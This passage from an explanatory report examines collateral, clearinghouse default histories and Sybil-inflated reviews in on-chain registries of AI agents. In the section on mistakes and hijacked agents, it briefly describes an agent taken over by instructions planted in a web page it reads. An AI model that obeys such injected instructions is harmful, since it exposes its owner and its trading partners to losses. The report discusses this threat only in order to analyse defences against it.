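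More temptation does not necessarily lead to more cheating. In one model where reputations change slowly, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a cheat, as long as honest work stays profitable after the cost of the stake. This result does not cover stakes that cost more than the fee. In that case, honest agents would probably leave, since they would lose money on every job.

Larger stakes also reduce quality. An agent with more money locked up earns less from each additional customer, so it has less reason to work hard for a better reputation. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

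Honest sellers face another cost if they can lose a stake through no fault of their own. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) studies a blockchain that buys computing work from several suppliers and may penalize all of them when one attacks. In one worked example, deposits worth only 5% of the cost of a missed delivery cut the blockchain's worst-case loss by 47.5%. In another, where a missed delivery cost less, deposits of the same relative size helped about a tenth as much. But suppliers may refuse to post a deposit they could lose even after delivering, so according to the paper, the scheme is practical only if the stakes are small. A milder version names several suppliers in advance and penalizes them only if all fail.

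Sellers can reduce the cost of collateral by sharing it, as members of clearinghouses do, or by staking something that costs little to lock up. Gatta and colleagues suggest staking tokens with few other uses or paying interest on the stake. But in a crisis, few people will want to buy a token that has few other uses.

### Mistakes and hijacked agents

A stake gives an agent's owner a reason to test for honest mistakes, though it cannot prevent them directly. If the agent accidentally ruins 2% of its jobs and forfeits $30 each time, the owner loses an average of 60 cents per job, so a test that halves the failures is worth up to 30 cents per job. An agent that fails 15% of the time would cost its owner an average of $4.50 on each $10 sale and would probably leave the market. Requiring sellers to forfeit collateral for accidents therefore pushes out unreliable sellers, but reliable ones have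 to raise their prices to cover the forfeits they still incur.

Hijacking is harder to deter with collateral. An attacker who takes over an agent, for example by planting instructions in a web page that it reads, loses nothing when a contract takes the agent's stake, no matter how large the stake is. The loss falls on the owner, who is also a victim, or on an insurer that posted the stake for a fee. If the hijacked agent belongs to the buyer, the seller's stake doesn't help, because the seller has done nothing wrong.

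A limit on how much an agent can handle works whether the agent fails through fraud, error or attack. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes setting that limit by testing the agent instead of asking how much collateral it can pledge. Three tests measure whether the agent keeps to its instructions when they are compressed, rejects invented facts, and changes its position when it should. The lowest score sets the limit. An agent's certification weakens over time, and any change to its model cancels it. Whoever delegates a job is also liable for the sub-agent's violations.

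Baxi proves that an agent's exposure stays under its limit, but this follows almost directly from imposing the limit. The proof also counts only the penalties written into contracts, and a buyer's real loss could be larger. The tests are dialogues and exercises rather than trades, so it is unclear how well they predict losses. Still, a $100 limit gives a buyer protection from a hijacked agent that a $100 stake does not.

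### Newcomers without capital

Collateral favours sellers that already have money. If sellers must deposit 41% of a trade's value, an agent with $100 can handle about $245 of trades at a time. A rival with $100,000 can handle a thousand times as much, even if it is no more honest. Buyers know least about newcomers and so want the largest deposits from them, although newcomers usually have the least cash.

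Anyone who wants to help run Ethereum directly has had to stake at least 32 ether as collateral, which has often been worth more than $50,000. People with less have mostly joined pools, and at one point the largest, Lido, controlled nearly a third of all staked ether. Many participants therefore ended up trusting a pool, although the stake was supposed to let strangers take part without trusting anyone.

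Newcomers to agent markets could similarly borrow a stake from the specialised insurers that Hu and Chen propose, but the insurer would then have to judge whether each newcomer is honest. A new seller could also build up a deposit from its own sales. Card processors often require this of risky merchants, holding back perhaps 10% of their sales for six months. A seller with $1,000 a month in sales would have $600 in reserve after six months. Its first customers would get little protection, so it would have to start with small jobs.

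### Collateral that loses its value

The deterrence rule applies to the stake's value when somebody takes it, not when the seller locks it up. If the stake's price could fall by a share d in the meantime, the seller has to lock up S / (1 − d). To be sure of having $30 left, the seller has to lock up $50 if the price could fall 40%, and $300 if it could fall 90%.

Collateral is most likely to fall sharply in value when a project accepts its own token. If a marketplace for agents turns out to be full of fraud, people will sell its token, and the stakes posted by the marketplace's sellers will shrink just as buyers make their claims. In November 2022 FTT, a token issued by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, fell from about $22 to under $3 within days as FTX collapsed. FTX's sister company, Alameda Research, had pledged FTT against loans, so that collateral lost most of its value just as the borrower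 failed.

Stablecoins are steadier but can still lose value. USDC fell to about 88 cents in March 2023, when part of its reserves was stuck in the failed Silicon Valley Bank, and recovered within days. Stablecoins also cost more to lock up, because the owner gives up the interest from lending them out.

### MakerDAO's auctions in March 2020

Even a large cushion of collateral is of limited use if nobody is ready to buy it. MakerDAO, a lending application on Ethereum, lends its own stablecoin, Dai. In 2020 a borrower had to lock up at least $150 of ether for every $100 of Dai. If the ether's value fell below that level, the contract seized it and auctioned it to repay the loan. The borrower was supposed to get back whatever remained after a 13% penalty.

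On 12 March 2020, as markets fell around the world, ether lost more than 40% of its value. A rush of transactions on Ethereum drove up network fees and delayed price updates. Automated bidding programs did most of the buying in MakerDAO's auctions, but many either offered fees too low for their bids to go through or ran out of Dai. An auction could close ten minutes after the last bid, and some bidders who faced no competition won ether for free.

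They took about $8.3 million of ether this way. Borrowers who had expected to get part of their collateral back received nothing, and MakerDAO's token holders later voted against compensating them. MakerDAO also had over $5 million of Dai in circulation that was not backed by collateral. It raised about $5.3 million to fill the gap by creating and selling more of its governance token, MKR. This worked because investors still thought MKR was worth buying.

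MakerDAO lengthened its auctions within days. It later replaced them with auctions whose price starts high and falls until someone accepts it, so a lone bidder can no longer wait for a price of zero while other bidders are stuck. Markets for AI agents would depend even more on automated buyers, and programs that follow similar rules could all stop bidding at the same time.

### Mango Markets and the meaning of "borrow"

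An accurate price feed can also overstate what collateral is worth. Mango Markets was a trading and lending application on the Solana blockchain. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of its token, MNGO, and borrowed about $110 million from other users' deposits against the inflated position. The contract valued the collateral at the market price, which collapsed once the buying stopped. Eisenberg returned about $67 million in a deal with Mango's token holders.

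A jury convicted Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the first two convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). Lawyers writing in Law360's *3 rulings show hurdles to proving market manipulation fraud* (2025) read the ruling as finding manipulation that prosecutors might be able to charge in another district, but no false statement that would amount to wire fraud.

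The acquittal depended on what Eisenberg had promised. Mango had no terms of service, and Subramanian found no evidence that its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. Eisenberg also had not misstated the value of the collateral, because the platform measured it automatically. Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that the word "borrow" itself implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral. They also compared Mango's code to the programs banks use to approve loans, as DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes.

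If the acquittal stands, a lender that relies on code alone may have no claim beyond the collateral it holds. A marketplace for agents could reduce that risk with written terms under which a party that forfeits its stake still owes the rest of the debt.

A similar question came up in early 2026 in the case of two brothers accused of tricking automated traders on Ethereum out of $25 million, whose first trial had ended with a hung jury. Ethereum had slashed part of their stake over an invalid signature, and Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether such a penalty works like a rule. According to DL News' *Court dispatch*, the defence lawyer called it a "disincentive". On that view, a party that accepts the slash has paid a price for its conduct but has not broken a promise.

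### What lenders ask for

Lending contracts have had several years of falling prices in which to adjust their collateral requirements. MakerDAO, since renamed Sky, later lowered the minimum for its standard ether loans to $145 of collateral per $100 borrowed. Aave, one of the largest lending applications, has recently required at least about $125 of ether for a $100 loan. It lends much less, or nothing, against smaller tokens, and it caps how much of a token it will accept, which limits the damage a manipulated price can do.

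These figures can be set beside the stakes proposed for agents:

| Arrangement | Collateral per $100 lent, paid or handled |
|---|---|
| MakerDAO ether loan, March 2020 | At least $150 |
| MakerDAO ether loan, after the change | At least $145 |
| Aave ether loan | About $125 |
| $10 dataset, even chance of proof, seller keeps the gain | $200 |
| Gatta and colleagues' formula, with the figures above | $41 |
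| Currency exchange under the Agentic Risk Standard | $10 |

Lenders ask for collateral worth more than the loan because an anonymous borrower can keep the whole loan, and because the collateral's price may fall. They don't need a margin for undetected fraud, since the contract can check whether the collateral is too low. The dataset buyer does need that margin, because half of all frauds go unproved. A stablecoin stake hardly moves in price, so the buyer needs little protection against falling prices. The $41 figure is calculated for an agent that can steal only half the money and always gets caught. If it could steal everything, the same formula would give $92. The $10 figure is low because an underwriter pays the rest of the loss.

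Full collateral suits a seller that already has as much money as the client is risking. A seller that can lock up $125 to exchange $100 of a client's currency could do the exchange with its own money and let the client pay on delivery.

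## What clearinghouses do when collateral runs out

Traders in futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, deposit far less than the full value of what they trade. The deposit was about 10% on the Paris sugar market in 1974 and about 8% for Hong Kong's stock-index futures in 1987. Contracts can stay open for months, and either side could run out of money in that time. Strangers accept these small deposits because a clearinghouse guarantees the trades and has other money to draw on if a deposit is too small.

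### How a small deposit can be enough

Suppose one trader agrees to buy a lot of sugar from another in three months for $100. Clearing works like this:

1. The clearinghouse replaces the contract with two new ones. It buys the sugar from the seller and sells it to the buyer, so neither trader depends on the other any more.
2. Each trader deposits initial margin, say $10.
3. Every day, the clearinghouse compares the contract with the market price. If the price falls to $95, the buyer pays $5, known as variation margin, and the clearinghouse passes it to the seller.
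4. If the buyer misses a payment, the clearinghouse declares a default and sells the buyer's contract to somebody else, usually at an auction among its members.

Because the loser pays every day, the initial margin has to cover only the price change between the last payment and the auction. If the buyer stops paying after the first $5 and the contract sells at a price of $88, the clearinghouse is $7 short, which the $10 initial margin covers. The international standards for clearinghouses, drawn up by two committees of central banks and securities regulators (CPSS-IOSCO 2012), require enough initial margin to cover such a gap with at least 99% confidence.

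The clearinghouse also chooses whom it deals with. As the Court of Appeal explains in *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024), a hedge fund such as Elliott cannot deal directly with the exchange's clearinghouse. It has to trade through a clearing member, a firm that has met the entry requirements and accepted the rules. If the fund doesn't pay its margin, the member has to. The clearinghouse therefore has to judge a few dozen firms, each of which judges its own clients.

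### Netting three debts

A clearinghouse can also reduce what its members owe. Suppose A owes B $100, B owes C $90 and C owes A $80. Settling these debts separately takes $270 of payments. If A goes bankrupt first, B loses up to $100 and still owes C $90, while A's liquidator can still collect $80 from C.

If all three debts run through a clearinghouse, each trader has a single balance. A owes $20, and B and C are each due $10. If A goes bankrupt, the possible loss is $20 instead of $100. But this works only if a bankruptcy court accepts the single balance. If the court let A's liquidator collect C's $80 in full and pay only a few cents on the dollar for the $100, the protection would disappear. The first of the international principles therefore requires a strong legal basis for everything a clearinghouse does.

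The traders could cancel part of the debts without a guarantor. Each owes at least $80 around the circle, so subtracting $80 from every debt leaves A owing B $20 and B owing C $10. If A then fails, B takes the whole loss. *Deepening the Secondary Market* (2026) describes such a system, called Cycles, and compares it with a clearinghouse in a five-member example. The clearinghouse settled more when nobody had spare cash, but its advantage disappeared quickly as more funding became available. It also concentrated the risk in one institution, whereas under Cycles each trader's risk stays with the partners it chose.

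### Who pays for a loss of 100

When a member defaults and the auction leaves a loss, the clearinghouse pays for it in a fixed order that the industry calls the default waterfall. According to the Chicago Fed's *The Goldilocks Problem* (2017), the defaulter's own margin and its share of the default fund go first. The clearinghouse's own capital comes next, and then the contributions of the other members. With made-up amounts for each layer, the payments look like this:

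| Layer | Money available | Loss of 100 | Loss of 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's margin | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Defaulter's share of the default fund | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clearinghouse's own capital | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other members' shares of the default fund | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Not covered | | 0 | 5 |

When a defaulting member's collateral runs out, the clearinghouse pays before the other members do, which gives it a reason to set margins carefully. If those payments don't cover the loss, its rules may let it demand more money from the members or cancel contracts at a price it sets.

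CPSS-IOSCO require a default fund that, with the clearinghouse's other resources, could withstand the default of the member that would cause the largest loss in "extreme but plausible" conditions. A clearinghouse that handles complex products, or that matters in several countries, must be able to withstand the two largest such defaults. The rule counts a member and its affiliates as one.

In most defaults, losses don't exceed the first layer, the defaulter's own margin. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a London clearinghouse had to unwind 66,390 of Lehman's interest-rate contracts, covering $9 trillion. This used about a third of Lehman's margin, according to *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. (A CCP, or central counterparty, is a clearinghouse.) Another BIS article, *CCP failures*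 (2018), counts only three outright clearinghouse failures in the previous 50 years.

### Paris 1974, Kuala Lumpur 1984 and Hong Kong 1987

None of the three clearinghouses that failed had a default fund to which all members contributed. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Examining the Causes of Historical Failures of Central Counterparties* (2021) finds other weaknesses they shared, including a few traders with enormous positions and weak or inattentive regulators.

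In Paris, the price of sugar rose sixfold in a year, and one clearinghouse member, Nataf, came to hold 56% of all open positions on behalf of about 600 small investors. Sugar then fell 21% between 21 November and 2 December 1974. Nataf was missing margin payments by 25 November, but the clearinghouse let it keep registering trades for another week, by which time Nataf's initial margin was gone.

A clearinghouse with little capital may have a good reason to delay declaring a default. Suppose it has 10 of its own money, and doing so today would cost it 6. If it waits, there is an even chance that the price recovers and it loses nothing, and an even chance that the loss grows to 30. The clearinghouse can lose only the 10 it has, so waiting costs it 5 on average. The average total loss is 15, and the members who are owed money bear the other 10.

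The French commerce minister closed the market at the clearinghouse's request. The clearinghouse then tried to settle all contracts at the average price of the previous 20 trading days, a price at which Nataf would not have been in default. Traders who had bet on a fall objected and offered to take over Nataf's position at the last market price. The clearinghouse refused, although this would have cost it less than a third of its capital. In June 1975 a court ruled the closure unlawful, and the clearinghouse never reopened.

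In Kuala Lumpur, a single trader, Loo Cheng Ghee, built up a huge bet against palm oil through one broker. When the clearinghouse told that broker to restrict his trading, Loo spread it among five others. All six brokers defaulted in March 1984. Some board members had positions in palm oil and reportedly felt too conflicted to step in earlier. When the market reopened a week later, the price had fallen by more than half, and a year later trading was down by over 95%.

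In Hong Kong, the trader Robert Ng and a handful of associates held more than half of the bets that the stock index would rise. On 19 October 1987 the index fell 11%, more than the initial margin covered. The New York market crashed that night, and Hong Kong's exchanges closed for the rest of the week. Members failed to pay nearly 30% of the margin they owed, which was more than all the money the guarantee company had.

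The government, the company's shareholders and members of the exchange put together HK$2 billion to keep the guarantee in force. They needed it because the futures fell 44% on the day trading resumed and 45 members defaulted. Cancelling the contracts instead could have made things worse, because many traders who had sold futures had bought shares to balance them and would have had to sell those shares into a falling market.

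Members, fund and supervision are all stronger now, but the other weakness is hard to remove. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that clearinghouses often leave members to monitor their own clients. If a client such as Loo trades through six members, his position can look small to each of them.

### Nasdaq Clearing, 2018

The Swedish clearinghouse Nasdaq Clearing had a modern default fund, and used most of it to cover the default of one member, the Norwegian power trader Einar Aas. Aas had bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018 the gap between them widened by 17 times the usual daily amount, according to FIA's *Deconstructing default*. Aas could not pay the margin call, and Nasdaq declared a default the next morning.

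Four other members bid for the position, and the winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had posted. Nasdaq paid €7 million from its own capital. The other €107 million came from the members' fund, which held €166 million. The members refilled it within a week.

The margin was too low for the position. Nasdaq had calculated it from only the previous year's price movements, then halved it because it assumed the two prices would keep moving in parallel, which was roughly what Aas was betting on. It charged nothing extra for the size of the position, although Aas held a large share of a shrinking market and any buyer would want a discount. Lehman's portfolio was far larger, but it was fairly balanced and part of a much bigger market, so other firms could take it over without trouble.

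Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial regulator, fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor for serious deficiencies, and an appeal court cut the fine to 250 million (*Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*). The regulator had also found an error in one of Nasdaq's margin calculations, but it clarified that it had not established that the error caused the 2018 loss (Finansinspektionen, 2021).

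A default fund can also cover losses from an honest mistake. In December 2013 a small Korean broker defaulted after a trading error, and the other members of its clearinghouse lost more than $40 million.

### The cancelled nickel trades of March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) came closer to using up every layer than any large clearinghouse in recent years, and avoided doing so by cancelling trades. After Russia invaded Ukraine, traders feared that sanctions would cut the supply of nickel. Tsingshan, a large metal producer, had bet heavily on a lower price. About 80% of its bet was in private contracts that the LME's clearinghouse, LME Clear, could not see (Heilbron, 2025, *Lessons From Trade Cancellation at the LME in March 2022*). As the price rose, Tsingshan and others had to find cash for margin or buy nickel to close their positions, and the buying pushed the price up further.

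On 7 March, three-month nickel rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $48,078. LME Clear called for about $7 billion of margin that day, and three members paid the first call late. Early the next morning the price more than doubled, to a peak of $101,365. Only fairly junior staff were on duty, and the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, found that they had switched off the automatic checks on unusual prices.

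LME Clear calculated that it would have to collect another $19.75 billion by nine o'clock. It estimated that 12 of its 45 clearing members would have defaulted and that the losses would have exceeded the default fund by about $400 million. Its chief executive feared a "death spiral". To close out a failed member's bet on a lower price, LME Clear would have had to buy nickel itself, which would have raised the price and caused more defaults.

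The London Metal Exchange stopped nickel trading at 8:15 and, at about noon, cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. This wiped out $1.3 billion of profits and matching losses, and let LME Clear calculate margins from the previous day's price. JP Morgan and other lenders then arranged emergency credit for Tsingshan. The nickel market stayed closed for eight days.

Elliott, which said it had lost $456 million of profit, sued the exchange together with the trading firm Jane Street. The Divisional Court ruled for the exchange in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The rulebook allowed the exchange to cancel trades, and the law requires exchanges to have this power for exceptional cases. The rules bound Elliott even though it was not a member, because members must include them in their contracts with clients. The Supreme Court refused to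 hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of investors then dropped their claims, according to the LME's *Judicial review*.

The FCA fined the exchange £9.2 million for inadequate controls. Large American banks lowered their internal credit ratings of LME Clear, and nickel trading on the exchange declined. Heilbron also warns that, under the court rulings, a clearinghouse whose exchange can cancel trades in an emergency may never lose its own capital, so it has less reason to watch for dangerous positions. It is hard to say whether cancelling the trades was a mistake, since nobody knows how far the spiral would have gone, but the cancellation took profits from traders who had not caused the problem.

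### Margin calls drain cash when it is scarce

Margin protects the clearinghouse by moving the strain onto its members. Variation margin passes from the losers to the winners, so the cash stays in the market, although it may reach the winners hours later. Initial margin stays locked up, and clearinghouses raise it when prices become more volatile. If initial margin rises from $10 to $20 per contract, a fund holding 1,000 contracts has to find $10,000 even if it has lost nothing. If it and thousands of others sell bonds to raise the money, bond prices fall and cause margin calls elsewhere.

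This happened in March 2020, as investors rushed to turn assets into cash at the start of the pandemic. Clearinghouses called for $140 billion of variation margin on 9 March, the highest daily figure of the period, and initial margin rose by roughly $300 billion over the month, according to Finadium's *BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO finalise analysis of margining practices during the March 2020 market turmoil*. The clearinghouses survived, but the pressure on the bond market eased only after the Federal Reserve began buying US government bonds, more than $1 trillion of them in about five weeks.

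In January 2025, international regulators published ten proposals in BCBS-CPMI-IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), mainly to let traders see how clearinghouses calculate initial margin and estimate what they might have to pay in a crisis. A companion report recommends practices for variation margin. According to JD Supra's *International bodies report on effective practices for streamlining variation margin*, it covers when clearinghouses make margin calls during the day, whether members can use spare collateral to meet them, and how clearinghouses pass payments on to the winners. These changes are sensible and should help firms prepare, but they don't reduce the total cash that firms can need in a crisis, so somebody still has to be able to lend it.

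### Crypto exchanges on 10 October 2025

Crypto exchanges that offer futures come much closer to relying on collateral alone. Almost any person or program can open an account. When a trader's collateral runs low, the exchange's software closes the position without anyone calling to ask for more margin, and an insurance fund covers any remaining loss. If the fund is not enough, many exchanges close the positions of traders on the winning side, a step they call auto-deleveraging.

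Suppose one trader buys a token at $100 with $5 of collateral, and another takes the opposite side. The price drops to $93 before the software can close the buyer's position. The buyer has lost $7 but has only $5 of collateral to pay with. If the insurance fund is empty, the exchange closes the winner's position at $95 instead of $93, and the winner gets $5 instead of $7.

On 10 October 2025 Donald Trump announced an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices collapsed within hours. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of positions, held by about 1.6 million traders, that exchanges forcibly closed in a day. The collateral lost was much smaller, because many traders had borrowed most of the value of their positions. Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, accounted for over half of the total and cut back winning positions on a large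 scale.

Some of these winners were hedging: they owned a token and also bet against it, so that a gain on one side would make up for a loss on the other. If the exchange closes the winning half during a crash, the trader is left with only the losing half. Binance also had a problem with how it valued some collateral. It priced a dollar-linked token called USDe by its own market, where the price briefly fell to about 65 cents while it stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance later paid users about $283 million for losses caused by this token and two others.

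Hyperliquid kept running without a rescue, and its rules for automatically cutting back winners existed before the crash, whereas the LME chose which trades to cancel that morning. But Hyperliquid stayed solvent partly because it did not pay the winners everything they had won. Traders on such an exchange can collect profits only up to the value of the losers' collateral plus whatever the insurance fund holds.

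A regulated clearinghouse can promise more than its margin covers. Its members have passed a check on their capital, and a member that defaults still owes any shortfall. Supervisors can force the clearinghouse to raise more money. In the worst cases, a government or a group of banks has provided cash that no rule required, as in Hong Kong in 1987 and for Tsingshan in 2022. Collateral is enough for ordinary defaults, and traders can count on being paid after an extraordinary one because of these other arrangements.

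### Which parts suit agents

Most purchases between agents need no clearing, because once an agent has paid, say, 32 cents and received its answer, neither side owes the other anything. Clearing matters when an obligation lasts, such as when an agent buys next quarter's computing at a fixed price or two agents trade on credit and settle later.

Netting suits agents that both buy and sell, but it does little for an agent that only buys, because it has nothing to set against its bills. *TradeMech* (2026) describes a method that needs no guarantor. The traders put their net balances into escrow, and the program pays out only when every balance has arrived. In the example with three debts, if A puts in $15 instead of $20, the program removes $5 of A's debt to B from the netting, and that $5 becomes an ordinary debt again. C still gets its full $10, while B gets $5 and has to pursue A for the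 other $5. Only B, which chose to deal with A, is worse off, so strangers don't pay for each other's mistakes, but B still needs to know who A is.

Daily margin requires a market price. *TokenBank* (2026) sets out margin rules for contracts on AI services. Each side first deposits a fixed share of the contract's size. After that, the required margin is the contract's current value to whichever side is ahead, plus another fixed share of its size. For a $1,000 contract with shares of 10% and 5%, each side deposits $100. If the price moves by $80, the requirement becomes $80 + $50 = $130, so both sides must deposit another $30, including the one that is $80 ahead. A clearinghouse would instead pay the side that is ahead. TokenBank's rule is cautious, but it would lock up more cash in a volatile market.

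TokenBank can also take the extra money from a linked wallet automatically. LME Clear gives members an hour to meet most margin calls during the day, while agents could pay in seconds. Faster payment gives losses less time to build up, but the owner also has less time to notice that its agent is draining the account.

This method fails at the first step for a half-finished custom model, because the model has no daily price and nobody can work out how much margin the seller should add. If the seller disappears, the clearinghouse has no standard contract to auction, and another developer might charge the full price to start again. Clearinghouses depend on contracts being alike, so an underwriter who has looked at the particular job is a better fit.

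*RAILS* (2026) proposes a clearing layer for trade between agents that would decide which trades clear, who has defaulted, how much margin each agent owes and what collateral to take. It leaves the default fund to payment companies and other institutions, including its size, who pays into it and the order in which it absorbs losses. This keeps the protocol simple, but the institutions holding the fund would bear the losses when somebody else set a margin too low, so they would probably want a say in setting margins. Regulators make clearinghouses put up some of their own capital to absorb losses before the members' capital does, so that a clearinghouse loses money when it sets margins badly.

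A clearinghouse's members would also want to know who the other members are. Gong notes that in regulated finance, a software agent cannot become a counterparty until somebody opens an account, passes identity checks and settles who is liable. On a blockchain, an agent needs only an address. Suppose each of 100 agents could cause a loss of $1,000, and a fund holds $2,000 to cover the two largest defaults. If one owner secretly runs 30 of those agents, a single failure could cost $30,000, and the other members would have agreed to share a risk they could not see.

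## How reputation and credit work when identities are cheap

An owner who secretly runs 30 agents can damage a reputation system as easily as they can damage a clearinghouse. The owner can drop a seller caught cheating, sell through another, and use the rest to write reviews.

### Why newcomers pay their dues

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analyzed how free names harm a market. In their model, many players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see each name's past behavior. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

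When players have permanent names, cooperating with everybody except those who cheated in the previous round makes cheating unprofitable. This strategy fails if new names are free, because a cheat can come back in the next round as a newcomer.

What works instead is to treat newcomers badly. Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, newcomers put up with it, and a veteran that changes its name has to go through it again. Each time, the newcomer ends up 2 points worse off than if both had cooperated, but the veteran gains only 1, so a point disappears. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the market loses this fraction of its possible gains:

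α / (2 − α)

The loss is 2.6% when 5% of players leave each round and 11% when 20% do. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. In markets for agents, the loss may be toward the higher figure, because owners can replace software whenever something better comes out.

Real newcomers face milder disadvantages while they earn trust. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods. When people traded playing cards online, the trader without a reputation had to send their cards first.

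A market could charge an entry fee for each name instead. Unlike a deposit, a fee doesn't require anyone to decide who misbehaved. But a $5 fee would hardly deter a seller that cheats 10,000 buyers out of 32 cents each, and a fee high enough to stop a rich cheat may keep out honest traders who have little money.

Friedman and Resnick preferred names that traders cannot replace. A trusted intermediary checks who each applicant is and certifies one name per person for each market. It uses a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it sign the name without seeing it. Traders can then stay anonymous but cannot start again under a new name. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to check the owners, since one owner can run any number of agents.

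### What a good name earned on eBay

eBay sellers could register again under a new name, but their score went back to zero. To measure what that score was worth, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, worked with a postcard dealer who had a score above 2,000 and a single complaint. The dealer prepared pairs of similar lots, and a random device decided which lot went on sale under the dealer's usual name and which under one of seven new ones. The dealer gave the same service under every name.

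Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, which sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new names. If the same discount applied to the $10 dataset, a seller that started again under a new name would earn about 75 cents less per sale, and its losses would match the gain from a $10 theft after about 14 sales. The new names collected between 5 and 17 good ratings during the experiment, but their prices did not measurably improve, so the discount probably lasts longer than that.

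Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers. People who had already left feedback for the dealer made up 24% of bidders on the established name's lots and 11% on the other lots, counting each bidder once per lot.

A second test found no difference between what buyers would pay new sellers with one or two complaints and what they would pay new sellers with none. The researchers think most buyers looked only at the total score, which complaints barely changed. But with 35 pairs, the test could easily have missed a small effect. The experiments are good evidence that a long record is worth money, but they don't show that buyers notice the first signs of cheating. eBay also let people rate each other only after completing an auction together, a requirement the main registry for AI agents doesn't have.

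### The ERC-8004 registries

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. By then they held 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 reviews.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
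| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of one review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no reviews once theirs are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The second row counts services that agents list, whether or not they work. An empty registration doesn't necessarily indicate fraud, because platforms register agents in bulk for their customers. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to different addresses.

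The reviews are a bigger problem. Anyone except an agent's owner or operator can review it, even if they have never dealt with it. A review consists of a number and a label, and the registry gives neither a fixed meaning. Some reviewers score from 0 to 5, others from 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The registry's summary function averages the numbers, so one extreme value can outweigh all the others. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero.

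Capping ratings at 100 would help less than one might expect. To lift an agent with n ratings from an average of m to a target τ, a cheat needs this many perfect ratings:

n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

An agent with four ratings averaging 85 needs two more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90. On each blockchain the median agent needed one, so making a typical agent look trustworthy cost between a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents. Without a cap, ruining an agent's score costs the same.

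There is little to gain from faking reviews so far. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median had received 70 cents, which is 259 times the cost of a fake review but too little for most people to bother stealing.

In their specification, the standard's designers warn about Sybil reviews and ask buyers to choose whose reviews to count rather than rely on the plain average. They expected other services to rate the reviewers, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports that those services did not yet exist. A buyer that counts only reviewers it already knows is fairly safe, but then the registry is of little use to a newcomer.

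The scores are also inconsistent across blockchains. The researchers found almost no correlation (0.05) between the two sets of scores for the 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base.

An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a dishonest trader could buy a good record instead of building one. But transferability can also encourage honesty, because an owner who plans to sell an identity has a reason to keep its record good until the sale.

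### How the researchers flagged the reviewers

A new blockchain account usually needs currency to pay network fees. The researchers traced each reviewer to the account that first sent it money and flagged reviewers that shared a source, excluding sources that were smart contracts.

Accounts that share a funding source may still have different owners, since customers of the same wallet company or exchange can share one. The method can also miss a careful cheat who funds each account separately. The flagged accounts are therefore best treated as suspicious, and the 59.2% flagged on BNB Smart Chain is only 45 accounts.

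The accounts' behavior makes the suspicion much stronger. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote about three quarters of all the reviews. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and all but one of the accounts then did nothing more. The researchers found this group by tracing a smart contract to the person behind it, so these 80 accounts are in addition to the flagged ones.

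Among agents that also had other reviews, flagged reviews raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of these reviews may come from automated rating services rather than from sellers promoting themselves.

The researchers recommend several changes to the standard:

- Mark registrations that are only placeholders, and leave them out of searches.
- Give each label a fixed unit and range.
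- Replace the average with a median or something similar, and limit how much one reviewer counts. One reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Require proof of a payment or a task, or at least count reviews with proof separately.
- Make influence cost more as the money at stake rises, for example through a deposit or by weighting reviews by what the reviewer paid.
- Group reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, and cap each group's influence.

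They have not built or tested these. The third and fourth look like clear improvements. The last would also silence honest customers who use the same wallet company, unless that company vouches for them individually.

### What proof of payment still allows

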